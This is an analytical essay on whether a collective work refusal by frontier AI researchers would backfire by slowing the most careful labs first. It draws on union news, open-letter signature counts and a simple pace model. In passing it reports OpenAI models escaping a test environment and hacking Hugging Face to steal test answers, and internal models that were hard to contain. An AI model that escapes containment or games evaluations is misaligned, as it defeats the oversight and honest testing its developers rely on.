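# Would collective refusal by AI researchers slow the most careful labs first?

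## What collective refusal is, and the argument that it backfires

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have proposed a collective refusal, in which researchers would agree to quit, strike or decline tasks rather than do work that makes AI more capable. Supporters hope the delay would give safety research time to catch up with capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, although some research does both. Others who share the fear object that they expect the researchers most willing to refuse to work mainly at the most careful companies. Those companies would then lose ground to less careful rivals and be left with the staff who worry least.

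The companies in question are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, OpenAI builds ChatGPT and Anthropic builds Claude. SpaceX competes with them through xAI, which it has absorbed. A lab is more careful than another if it gives up more speed or profit for safety, and people dispute how the labs rank. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic turned down Pentagon terms that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted, and the Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The refusal hurt Anthropic, but it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is weak evidence about how much speed the company would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

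Researchers at these labs have unusual bargaining power because few people can do their jobs. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, calls them irreplaceable for the moment and points to pay packages that reach a billion dollars. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, heard from staff at Google DeepMind's London office that the company is so worried about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. They also said the technology moves so fast that a new hire's training may be out of date by the time it ends.

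Google's recent history fits this picture less well. In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. But in 2024 the company fired 50 people who had protested a contract with the Israeli government, and staff letters in 2026 failed to stop its latest Pentagon deal. Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had reduced their leverage. Perhaps both accounts are right, and the scarcity protects the people who train frontier models much better than it protects Google's workforce at large. That protection may also be temporary. Lovely expects these researchers to lose their leverage once AI systems can do AI research, because labs could then buy computer chips instead of employing their most expensive staff.

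### Four ways to refuse

Resigning is the simplest form of refusal. Sofia Liguori, a theoretical physicist, left Google DeepMind over military contracts that, in her view, lacked proper human oversight of automated killing. She then published the terms of her employment agreement, including a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses. Resigning can therefore give a researcher influence from outside the lab, but they lose whatever influence they had inside, and the lab can replace them with someone who has no such scruples.

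In an open strike, researchers keep their jobs but stop work together until the employer meets a demand. An employer can end a strike over pay by paying more. A lab can't settle a strike to halt capabilities work by offering better terms for the same work, because that work is what the strikers want stopped. If it fully met the demand, it would have to move them to other work or let them go. Narrower demands, such as a pause of fixed length or a larger share of staff and computing power for safety work, leave more room for a deal.

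A researcher can also decline capabilities tasks and stay employed, most obviously by moving to safety work. The lab loses that person's labour on its next model but keeps a colleague who attends meetings, sees the results and can object to a release. The complaint that refusal empties a lab of its cautious people therefore applies least to this form of refusal.

The research strike is a covert version of the same thing. Google DeepMind's UK staff have considered it as a way to press their demands. According to the Guardian, as quoted by Lovely, staff would stop doing work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, but would continue making minor updates to avoid detection. Management would have nobody obvious to fire and no vacancy to fill. But secrecy makes the refusal harder to spread, because researchers at other labs can't match a strike they don't know about. It also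 requires people with an ethical complaint to mislead their employer day after day. A conditional pledge, which binds each signer only once enough others have signed, suits open forms of refusal much better.

### The union at Google DeepMind

The London staff who suggested the research strike have gone further towards organised refusal than most of their peers. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the union. That figure doesn't measure support among all staff, because only people who had already joined the union voted, and Nolan notes that there had been no general staff ballot. *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern*, an item from the news aggregator AInauten, reports that several hundred people voted to unionise, in an office where recognition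 would have covered about 1,000.

The staff want Google to keep its AI away from the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military. They want it to restore the promise it dropped in February 2025 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. Only that right comes close to a refusal of capabilities work, and the organisers have military projects in mind. The research strike would slow Gemini, but its purpose is to put pressure on Google, so staff would presumably go back to improving Gemini once Google gave way on weapons.

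Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". The company offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months. According to Reuters, the offer opened a window of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent state body, to impose recognition. Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that in November Google also agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, after a new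 law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

As of December 1, 2026, the ballot had not yet taken place. It will cover 1,200 people, and Steinhorn writes that the organisers hope more than half will vote. A win may not bring the right they care about most, because DeepMind's legal position is that staff can bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay but have no say over which contracts or technologies they work on.

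Nothing in the news points to a joint stoppage by researchers at several frontier labs. Liguori, who took part in the union drive before resigning, asked Steinhorn to imagine a strike by the people behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike." The argument that collective refusal across labs would backfire is therefore a prediction about what is still only a proposal.

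### Where the argument came from

The worry that pressure would slow the most careful developers first was raised about AI companies before anyone applied it to their staff. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, December 2022) sets out the blogger Scott Alexander's reasons for disliking attempts to slow the technology. Alexander feared that such attempts would mostly slow the United States and let other countries win the race. Similarly, he feared that criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, so that reckless companies would win. Moral pressure works only on people who are open to it, so it slows the more conscientious firms without affecting their competitors.

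Grace, who disputes much of this, also recorded a second argument, that safety-minded people (those who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and choose their work accordingly) can push a company towards safer choices by taking capabilities jobs there. Grace's list of possible ways to slow AI included organising the researchers who think their work could kill everyone, so that they all stop together. The proposal and both halves of the objection to it were already in print, but nobody had yet connected them.

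A later exchange on an internet forum came closer. It began with a plea for everyone employed at an AI lab to quit. One commenter advised them to stay, despite putting the chance that AI will kill us all above 50%. The commenter argued that the lab would probably find a replacement almost as good at capabilities work and far less troubled by the danger, and that it was better to still be working there when many lab workers might press their bosses for a pause. The original poster suggested a strike instead. The commenter answered that a strike would only get people fired for now, though it might achieve something in a year or two. The original poster replied that firing expensive AI researchers would set off a media storm that no lab would want, and that the staff should unionise. The commenter liked the idea of a union but cautioned that it might put salaries ahead of human survival.

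The commenter was arguing against quitting alone, and rather hoped for collective action later. People often confuse that argument with the case against collective refusal. The argument against quitting alone is that the lab will hire someone else and AI will advance at the same pace. The scarcity of skilled researchers is a good answer to this when many refuse together, because a lab can replace one person in a month or two but would struggle to replace two hundred at once. The backfire argument still applies, and scarcity partly strengthens it. If a lab cannot replace the people who refuse, the refusal slows that lab, so it matters a great deal which lab it is.

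### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety-minded researchers work mainly at careful labs.
2. A refusal therefore takes a larger share of the staff at careful labs than at less careful ones.
3. Careful labs therefore lose ground to their rivals.
4. The people who remain at work are less cautious, on average, than the workforce was before.
5. The lost ground and the less cautious workforce together raise the risk of catastrophe by more than the delay lowers it.

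In a hypothetical example, two labs have 1,000 researchers each. At the careful lab 400 of them are safety-minded, at its rival 100, and half of the safety-minded researchers at each lab resign. The careful lab loses 200 people, a fifth of its researchers, and the rival loses 50, a twentieth. If having fewer researchers slows a lab at all, the careful lab's lead (the number of months by which it is ahead) shrinks, or its deficit grows. The resignations also have a composition effect, lowering the safety-minded share of researchers from 40% to 25% at the careful lab and from 10% to about 5% at the rival.

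If each lab instead has 250 safety-minded researchers and half of them again resign, both labs lose 125 people, so neither gains on the other. But the safety-minded share still falls from 25% to about 14% at both. This composition effect requires only that those who leave are more cautious than those who stay. Showing that safety-minded researchers are evenly spread across the labs would therefore refute the first three premises as they stand, but not the fourth.

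The second premise need not follow from the first. Researchers who joined a careful lab because they trust it may be the last to walk out. One Google DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff believe in their founder and mission more blindly than people at other labs do, though some are warming to the idea of organising. One anonymous remark about a competitor proves little, but if it is right, the lab with the most safety-minded researchers need not lose the most work. Participation can also differ between labs for reasons unrelated to caution. In Britain, a state body can force DeepMind to recognise a union for its London staff, whose main grievance is military. If they went on strike, DeepMind would lose the most work because of British labour law and the war in Gaza.

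The third premise depends on how much a lab's pace depends on the people who refuse, and on how fast it can replace them. A lab that fills its vacancies quickly keeps its place in the race, but the new staff are people who were willing to take the jobs, which makes the composition effect worse. If it can't fill them, it falls behind but avoids that further dilution. Opponents of refusal therefore count some of the same vacancies twice if they assume that careful labs will both lose a great deal of ground and fill up with less cautious replacements. If researchers instead stay but decline capabilities tasks, the lab loses their labour on the next model and still has cautious people on its staff.

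The argument depends on its last premise, which compares the reduction in risk from the delay (*D*) with the increase from careful labs losing ground (*L*) and the increase from a less cautious workforce (*C*). Refusal backfires only if *L* + *C* is greater than *D*. If careful labs lose no ground, *L* is zero, but the objection can still succeed if *C* alone is greater than *D*. If the refusers stay at their labs, *C* may be close to zero, and *L* would then have to exceed *D* largely on its own. Someone can therefore accept all of the first four premises and still favour refusal because they think *D* is greater than *L* + *C*.

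## Are safety-minded researchers concentrated at careful labs?

There seems to be no public count of how many safety-minded researchers each lab employs. The nearest substitute is the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government about the speed of AI development. Nearly half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic, the frontier lab with perhaps the strongest reputation for caution. This is roughly what we would expect if the first premise were true. But the letter made a mild request, and signing it doesn't show that someone would stop work, which is what the backfire argument is about.

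### The letter and its signatories

The letter came out on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then speed up until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to have the option of slowing the whole field later, because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

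Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the signatories as "verified" but doesn't explain how anyone checked where they worked. Readers can look up most of the signatories, but they have to trust the organisers about the nearly one quarter who are anonymous.

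*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 worked elsewhere, some at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines.

Anthropic is a much smaller company than Google, so these totals understate the difference between them. That evening the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each of three labs by the lab's staff count on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

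| Lab | Signatures in akrolsmir's copy | Signatures in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

On these figures, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. thezvi also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list. Two days later Le360 included xAI among the signatories' employers, so apparently someone there had signed by then, but probably very few people had.

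The list kept growing for at least a few days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a total of 1,324 signatures by August 2, 190 more than in akrolsmir's copy. Those later signatures can't have closed the gap, because if all 190 had come from OpenAI, its share would have risen to only about 5%, and if all had come from Google, its share would still have been below 4%.

### Problems with the numbers

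Trask's staff numbers depend on who keeps a LinkedIn profile up to date. The premise is about researchers, but the staff numbers include people who do no research, as does the list of signatories, which has recruiters, lawyers and account executives on it. OpenAI, as the larger company, may employ proportionally more people in sales and support. Even if every signatory were a researcher, researchers would have to make up about three times as large a share of Anthropic's staff as of OpenAI's, say 60% against 20%, for the gap between the two companies to disappear. A difference that large would be surprising, so the mix of jobs probably explains some of the gap but not all of it.

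Google's figure has a different flaw, and correcting it would widen the gap. Trask appears to have divided signatures from anywhere in Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone, and at least one signatory works in Google's cloud business. If others also work outside DeepMind, DeepMind's true share is below 1.9%.

Signing was also harder at some labs than at others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several co-founders, and the company endorsed the letter, so an employee who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. At Meta, the chief scientist signed on the same day that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports. A signature from Meta may therefore indicate stronger feelings than one from Anthropic. The same may be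 true of xAI, where a worried employee could have had good reasons to keep quiet, so the near absence of xAI from the list is only weak evidence that nobody there is worried.

This explanation works less well for the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because OpenAI endorsed the letter too. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed. Dozens of Anthropic employees signed anonymously, so some people saw a risk in signing even when their company had endorsed the letter.

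Willingness to sign was spread across the labs much more evenly among the most senior researchers than among staff at large. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and wrote that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, as well as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed within two days. Losing a handful of leading researchers would presumably hurt a lab more than losing a hundred people in sales. But these researchers run the capabilities programmes, and they kept running them after they signed.

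### Other ways to measure it

An alternative is to count safety staff. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, offers a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a database that includes staff numbers for many AI companies. Someone could use the postings to estimate what share of each lab's hiring is for safety work. The estimate would cover only two labs, and it would reflect the companies' hiring priorities more than their employees' beliefs.

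A count of safety teams would also include the wrong people. A researcher who does only safety work has no capabilities work to refuse, and would carry on as before if the refusal meant declining tasks. The argument that careful labs would fall behind depends on safety-minded people in capabilities jobs, and the count would miss all of them. The list of signatories does include a few. At least six people at OpenAI gave their area of work as pretraining, the stage when a model first learns from huge amounts of text. Most signatories at Anthropic gave no job title or called themselves members of technical staff, so we can't tell from the list whether Anthropic has more such people.

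Surveys of lab employees would be better still. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults about AI's future. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees took part in August 2026. That is more than twice as many Anthropic employees as had signed the letter, and roughly a quarter of the company if Trask's LinkedIn figure is right. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the American adults. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

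Someone who expects progress that fast has more reason to worry about it, but also more reason to be excited. The survey's main findings are about capabilities and jobs, and they don't show how many of the staff fear a catastrophe or would stop work to prevent one. Because the survey covered only Anthropic, it also can't show whether the lab differs from its rivals. Testing the premise would require an anonymous survey of researchers at every frontier lab, using the same questions, including one about the conditions under which they would stop work.

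Moves between labs are easier to observe, at least when the people are well known. Amodei and Jack Clark, among others, left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned in 2024 and now works at Anthropic. These moves fit the premise, but not everyone who leaves OpenAI goes to Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who led that safety team with Leike, now runs Safe Superintelligence. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left to work on policy outside the labs. Departures from the industry like his make OpenAI less cautious but don't add to Anthropic's caution.

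People also choose employers for their speed. In an online discussion of AI unions, one commenter recalled articles about researchers who had left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found it too slow and cautious. If such moves are common, impatient researchers gather at the faster labs and careful ones gather elsewhere, which makes the premise more likely to be true. A few famous careers and one commenter's memory of some articles can't establish how common either pattern is.

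### Worry at both Anthropic and OpenAI

Four months after the letter, Axios published the best evidence that worry isn't confined to one careful lab. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees at both no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Others weren't convinced and said the companies should stop training new models.

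"Many" could mean fifty people or several thousand. The sources chose to talk to a reporter, and alarmed people have more reason to do that than others. Mills also doesn't say how the worried employees were divided between the two companies, so Anthropic could still have three times as many in proportion to its size. But the report does make it hard to believe the simplest version of the premise, in which Anthropic employs nearly all the researchers who might refuse and its main rival employs only a few.

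The report is about the two companies whose staff had already signed the letter in the largest numbers, so it isn't evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If opponents of refusal are worried about rivals such as Meta and xAI, evidence of alarm at OpenAI doesn't address their concern. Even if equal shares of the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI refused, a third lab could still gain on both.

Doubting whether a model should be released is also narrower than objecting to capabilities work. Some people inside the companies have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use, and a researcher could support that while continuing to make the models more capable. The employees who want training to stop are much closer to the people a collective refusal would require, but nobody has reported how many there are.

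### Researchers who want to go faster

Supporters of organised refusal tend to assume that researchers are more cautious than their employers. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that because AI workers are hard to replace, a union that organised them across several labs could demand a pause or slower development even if their employers objected.

Several people on such forums doubted that the workers would want this. One, who had talked to a couple of people in the labs, thought most researchers and engineers might want AI to advance at least as fast as their managers do. Some enjoy working on new technology or hope to change the world, and many own shares in the company. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* also warned that workers may care less about safety than management does.

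A defender of unions replied that organised workers often stop work or press for better safety, and knew of no union that had pushed for more speed. The answer was that workers usually act on dangers to themselves, and much less often on harms that fall mainly on other people, such as pollution. The risk from AI has features of both. A researcher who expects an AI catastrophe expects to be among its victims, but everyone else shares that danger, while the researcher personally receives the salary and stock.

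The doubters' most striking example comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board existed partly to keep commercial interests in check, but more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return and threatening to leave for Microsoft if the board refused. Altman was soon reinstated.

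The board had not given a safety reason for the dismissal, and the employees stood to lose their company along with their chief executive, so their signatures don't show that they opposed safety. Brundage was one of the first to sign, and left a year later warning that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for advanced AI. At least one other signatory had second thoughts after learning more. The workforce has also changed greatly since then. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would make up about 7% of the people who listed OpenAI as their employer in July 2026.

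By late 2026 the roles appear to have reversed, at least among the people who talked to Mills. They feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and employees at more than one frontier company said their bosses had lost touch with how serious the risks were. So whether staff are more cautious than management seems to depend on the year and the issue. There is little evidence that researchers as a class want either to slow down or to speed up.

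### Worry and willingness to refuse

Anthropic probably has a larger share of safety-minded staff than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does, though it is uncertain how much larger, and there is almost no evidence about xAI. But safety-minded staff slow a lab's progress only if they stop contributing to it, and few signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have shown any wish to do that.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One OpenAI signatory wrote that they were not in favour of stopping. Another, Geoff Penington, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Penington is worried about capabilities work but is apparently still doing it. The former Microsoft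 executive Steven Sinofsky made the same point more harshly about the bosses on the list, writing that they "could just stop".

The signatories answered this in the letter itself, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found a similar view among American AI leaders, who increasingly thought that a slowdown might be needed but that no single lab could risk going first. This is the backfire argument applied to a whole company. People who accept it have a reason not to refuse unless their rivals' staff refuse too, and the letter suggests that such people are most common at Anthropic. So the researchers whose departure would supposedly cripple the careful lab may be the most convinced that they should stay.

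Even if a larger share of Anthropic's staff were worried, Anthropic and OpenAI could lose equal shares of their staff if worried people at Anthropic were less willing to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that Trask's percentages were the true shares of worried staff. If one in six of the worried people at Anthropic and half of those at OpenAI refused to work, each lab would lose between 1.6% and 1.7% of its staff. Anthropic's employees might be less willing to refuse because they think their lab should stay ahead. But worried people at OpenAI may instead be the more reluctant group, since they have already stayed through several years in which like-minded colleagues left.

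Google DeepMind is the clearest case where worry about AI and willingness to refuse work don't match. It had the lowest share of signatures of the three labs, but its London staff are the ones who have voted for union recognition and discussed a research strike. Lovely reports that many of them were troubled by what they saw as their complicity in the war in Gaza. According to Lee (2026), 176 Google employees and 47 OpenAI employees signed a February 2026 petition against military uses of AI. Google's far larger workforce may explain much of that difference. Sofia Liguori signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at DeepMind, but resigned over military contracts.

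## How far would a careful lab fall behind?

If a refusal takes more researchers from a careful lab than from its rival, the careful lab will lose some of its lead, which could be anything from a few days to all of it. The amount depends on how many people refuse at each lab, how heavily progress depends on researchers, how long the refusal lasts and how large the lead was at the start. A simple model relates these quantities.

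Let a lab's normal pace be 1, meaning one month of progress per month. If a share *s* of its researchers keep working, then

pace = *s*ᵇ

where *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much progress depends on labour as against computing power. If *b* is 0, staff numbers make no difference. If *b* is 1, a lab that loses 30% of its researchers slows by 30%. For values in between it slows by less than that, because the people who remain have more computing power each and can drop the least promising experiments.

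These numbers are only illustrative. Lab A, the careful one, leads lab B by three months, and 30% of researchers refuse at A and 5% at B. With *b* at 0.5, each lab's pace is the square root of the share of its researchers still working, which is about 0.84 for A and 0.97 for B. Over 12 months, A loses about 2.0 months of progress and B about 0.3, so A's lead shrinks to about 1.3 months. Over 24 months, A loses about 3.9 months and B about 0.6. The difference of 3.3 months is more than A's original lead, so B has passed A.

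The result is very sensitive to *b*:

| *b* | A loses in 12 months | B loses in 12 months | A's lead after 12 months | B passes A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 months | 0.1 months | 2.6 months | about 100 months |
| 0.3 | 1.2 months | 0.2 months | 2.0 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 2.0 months | 0.3 months | 1.3 months | 22 months |
| 0.8 | 3.0 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 14 months |

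The estimate also depends on how many people refuse, and 30% is a lot. If everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* refused, and researchers had signed at the same rate as other staff, about 10% of researchers at Anthropic and 3% at OpenAI would refuse. Anthropic would then lose about 0.4 months to OpenAI in a year with *b* at 0.5, and only about 0.8 months even with *b* at 1. For Anthropic to lose a lead of several months, far more people would have to refuse than signed the letter, or the refusal would have to last for years.

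### A limit on the total delay

Supporters of refusal want to delay the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has. In the first year of the example, A stays in front, so the frontier is delayed by the same 2.0 months as A. Once B has passed A, further delays at A don't delay the frontier. After 24 months, A has lost 3.9 months but the frontier has lost only 3.6 months, which is A's original 3-month lead plus the 0.6 months that B lost.

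This holds for any numbers. Without the refusal, A would be at the frontier and B would be behind it by A's lead. With the refusal, the frontier is at least as advanced as B, and B has fallen short of its normal position only by its own loss. So:

delay to the frontier = the smaller of (A's loss) and (A's lead + B's loss)

If everyone at A stopped work for a year and everyone at B carried on, A would lose 12 months, but the frontier would be delayed by only 3. If there are several rivals, each one limits how much the frontier can be delayed, and the lowest limit applies. If the careful lab is already behind, its losses don't delay the frontier at all.

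Suppose the two labs are the same size, and the same number of refusers are split evenly between them, 17.5% at each. By the same formula, both labs lose 1.1 months in the first year and A keeps its whole lead. The uneven refusal delays the frontier by nearly twice as much in that year because it slows the leading lab more, but A loses more than half its lead.

B may lose more than its own refusals would suggest, because labs learn from whoever is ahead. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. If that's right, slowing the leader also slows its followers somewhat, and the limit on the total delay is a little higher than it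 looks.

### Labour and computing power

No value for *b* is well established. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional pledge, gave a reason it might be low. In the commenter's worst case, capability depends on model size, training data quality and the amount of experience the model gets, so progress comes more from resources than from researchers. The proposal's author replied that, by general consensus, labs still need their researchers and a walkout would slow the labs down, but agreed that researchers might not be able to have a major impact for much longer.

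Anthropic's spending suggests that *b* is low. In the standard economic version of this formula, *b* is the share of its research budget that a company spending efficiently devotes to labour, with the rest going to computing. According to 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's final prospectus lists about $901 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure. About half falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. If each of the 5,567 people who listed Anthropic as their employer in July cost it $1 million a year, its payroll would be under $6 billion. Even if only half of the computing power went to research, labour would be about a tenth of the research budget, which suggests a *b* of about 0.1.

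That figure is probably too low for a sudden walkout, because it describes a company that has had time to choose its mix of people and chips. A lab can't replace its staff with chips in the month after they leave, and chips contribute little if nobody knows how to use them well. The formula also gives results for very large refusals that are hard to believe unless AI systems could do the research themselves. With *b* at 0.1, a lab that lost 99% of its researchers would still run at 63% of its normal pace.

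### The work that AI systems already do

AI models already do some of the work of AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, Axios reported, and said in an October securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September. Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

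A refusal by people doesn't reduce the research work that AI systems do. If AI systems do a fraction *a* of a lab's research labour, and a fraction *s* of the human labour remains after a refusal, the lab keeps *a* + (1 − *a*)*s* of its research labour. If *a* is 0.26, lab A in the example keeps 78% of its research labour instead of 70%, and loses 1.4 months in a year instead of 2.0. If AI systems did half the work, it would lose 0.9 months.

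Automation gives the most protection to the lab where the most people refuse. If A alone had automated 26% of its research, its lead after a year would be 1.9 months instead of 1.3. If B alone had done so, A's lead would hardly change, because refusal would have slowed B only a little. Automation at a careful lab therefore weakens the backfire argument, but it also weakens the case for refusing, because refusal delays the frontier by less.

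But the calculation assumes that AI systems can carry on without the people who refuse. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because AI agents now handled much of it. Fortune also reports that the heaviest users at other companies spend more than ten times as much on agents as a typical researcher. If one person directs dozens of agents, that person's refusal could idle the agents too, at least until a colleague takes them over.

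A lab's pace will also depend on how freely it uses its newest models for research. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much a lab would be delayed if it kept such a rule as AI took over research. The median estimate was that it would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A less careful lab without such a rule would avoid that delay, and would have more AI labour to fall back on if its researchers refused to work.

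### Senior researchers and replacements

The model counts every researcher equally, but a lab's progress may depend heavily on a few of them. Suppose the 50 most senior of lab B's 1,000 researchers contribute as much as the other 950 together. If 50 people refuse and 20 of them are senior, B loses 5% of its headcount but about 22% of its research labour. With *b* at 0.5, B falls behind by 1.4 months in a year instead of 0.3. A small number of senior refusers at the less careful lab could therefore offset much of a far larger refusal at the careful one.

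The job market suggests that labs do see a few people this way. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies hiring repeatedly from the same small pool, and departures that can interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. High pay for such people is compatible with a low *b*, because someone who decides how to use billions of dollars' worth of chips can be extremely valuable to a lab that would lose very little if an average researcher left.

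A lab that fills a senior vacancy from this pool usually takes the person from a competitor. If a careful lab, A, replaced its refusers with people from a competitor, B, then B would slow down too, and A would recover some of its lead. If B hired from A instead, A would fall further behind. So the outcome depends partly on which lab these researchers would rather work for once a refusal has begun.

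A careful lab could find it harder to recruit after a collective refusal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If hundreds of its researchers announced that the work was too dangerous to continue, candidates who care about such practices might well stay away. A lab that recruits mostly on pay or computing power would have less trouble, because its candidates don't choose it for its caution.

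Even so, a careful lab would probably fill its vacancies soon. Axios, citing a source familiar with the matter, reports that Amodei has worried about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money. A lab that attracts such people can replace its refusers if it is willing to hire them. If A filled half of its vacancies at once, it would lose 0.9 months in the year instead of 2.0.

### How close the labs are

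In May 2026, a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. The estimate used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 160, Meta's Muse Spark had 155 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 154. The commenter assumed the leaders' scores rise by 13.6 points a year, which puts Meta 4.4 months behind and xAI 5.3. The lower end of the range probably allows for the age of the models. Grok 4.20 was already three months old, so it may have been only about two months behind when it came out.

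The commenter concluded that a year-long pause would need the help of people at xAI. The limit on the total delay leads to the same conclusion, because if xAI is five months behind and nobody there refuses, no amount of refusal elsewhere can delay the frontier by more than about five months.

Those scores are now seven months old, and the gaps among the leaders appear smaller. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described GPT-5.5 as widely considered on a par with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic had the advantage by late August, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which reported Sam Altman's admission that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in pretraining research. Amodei wrote in November, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese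 models. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will probably end up with less than a month of lead to use for safety.

If lab A's lead in the example were one month instead of three, lab B would pass it after about seven months instead of 22. The limit on the total delay would also be lower. Even if every researcher in the United States refused, that could delay the frontier by only 6 to 12 months, plus any time the Chinese labs lost because their own researchers refused or because they had less to copy.

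All these comparisons mainly use models that are available to the public. The labs also have stronger models they haven't released, so a lab that holds its models back for safety testing will look further behind than it is.

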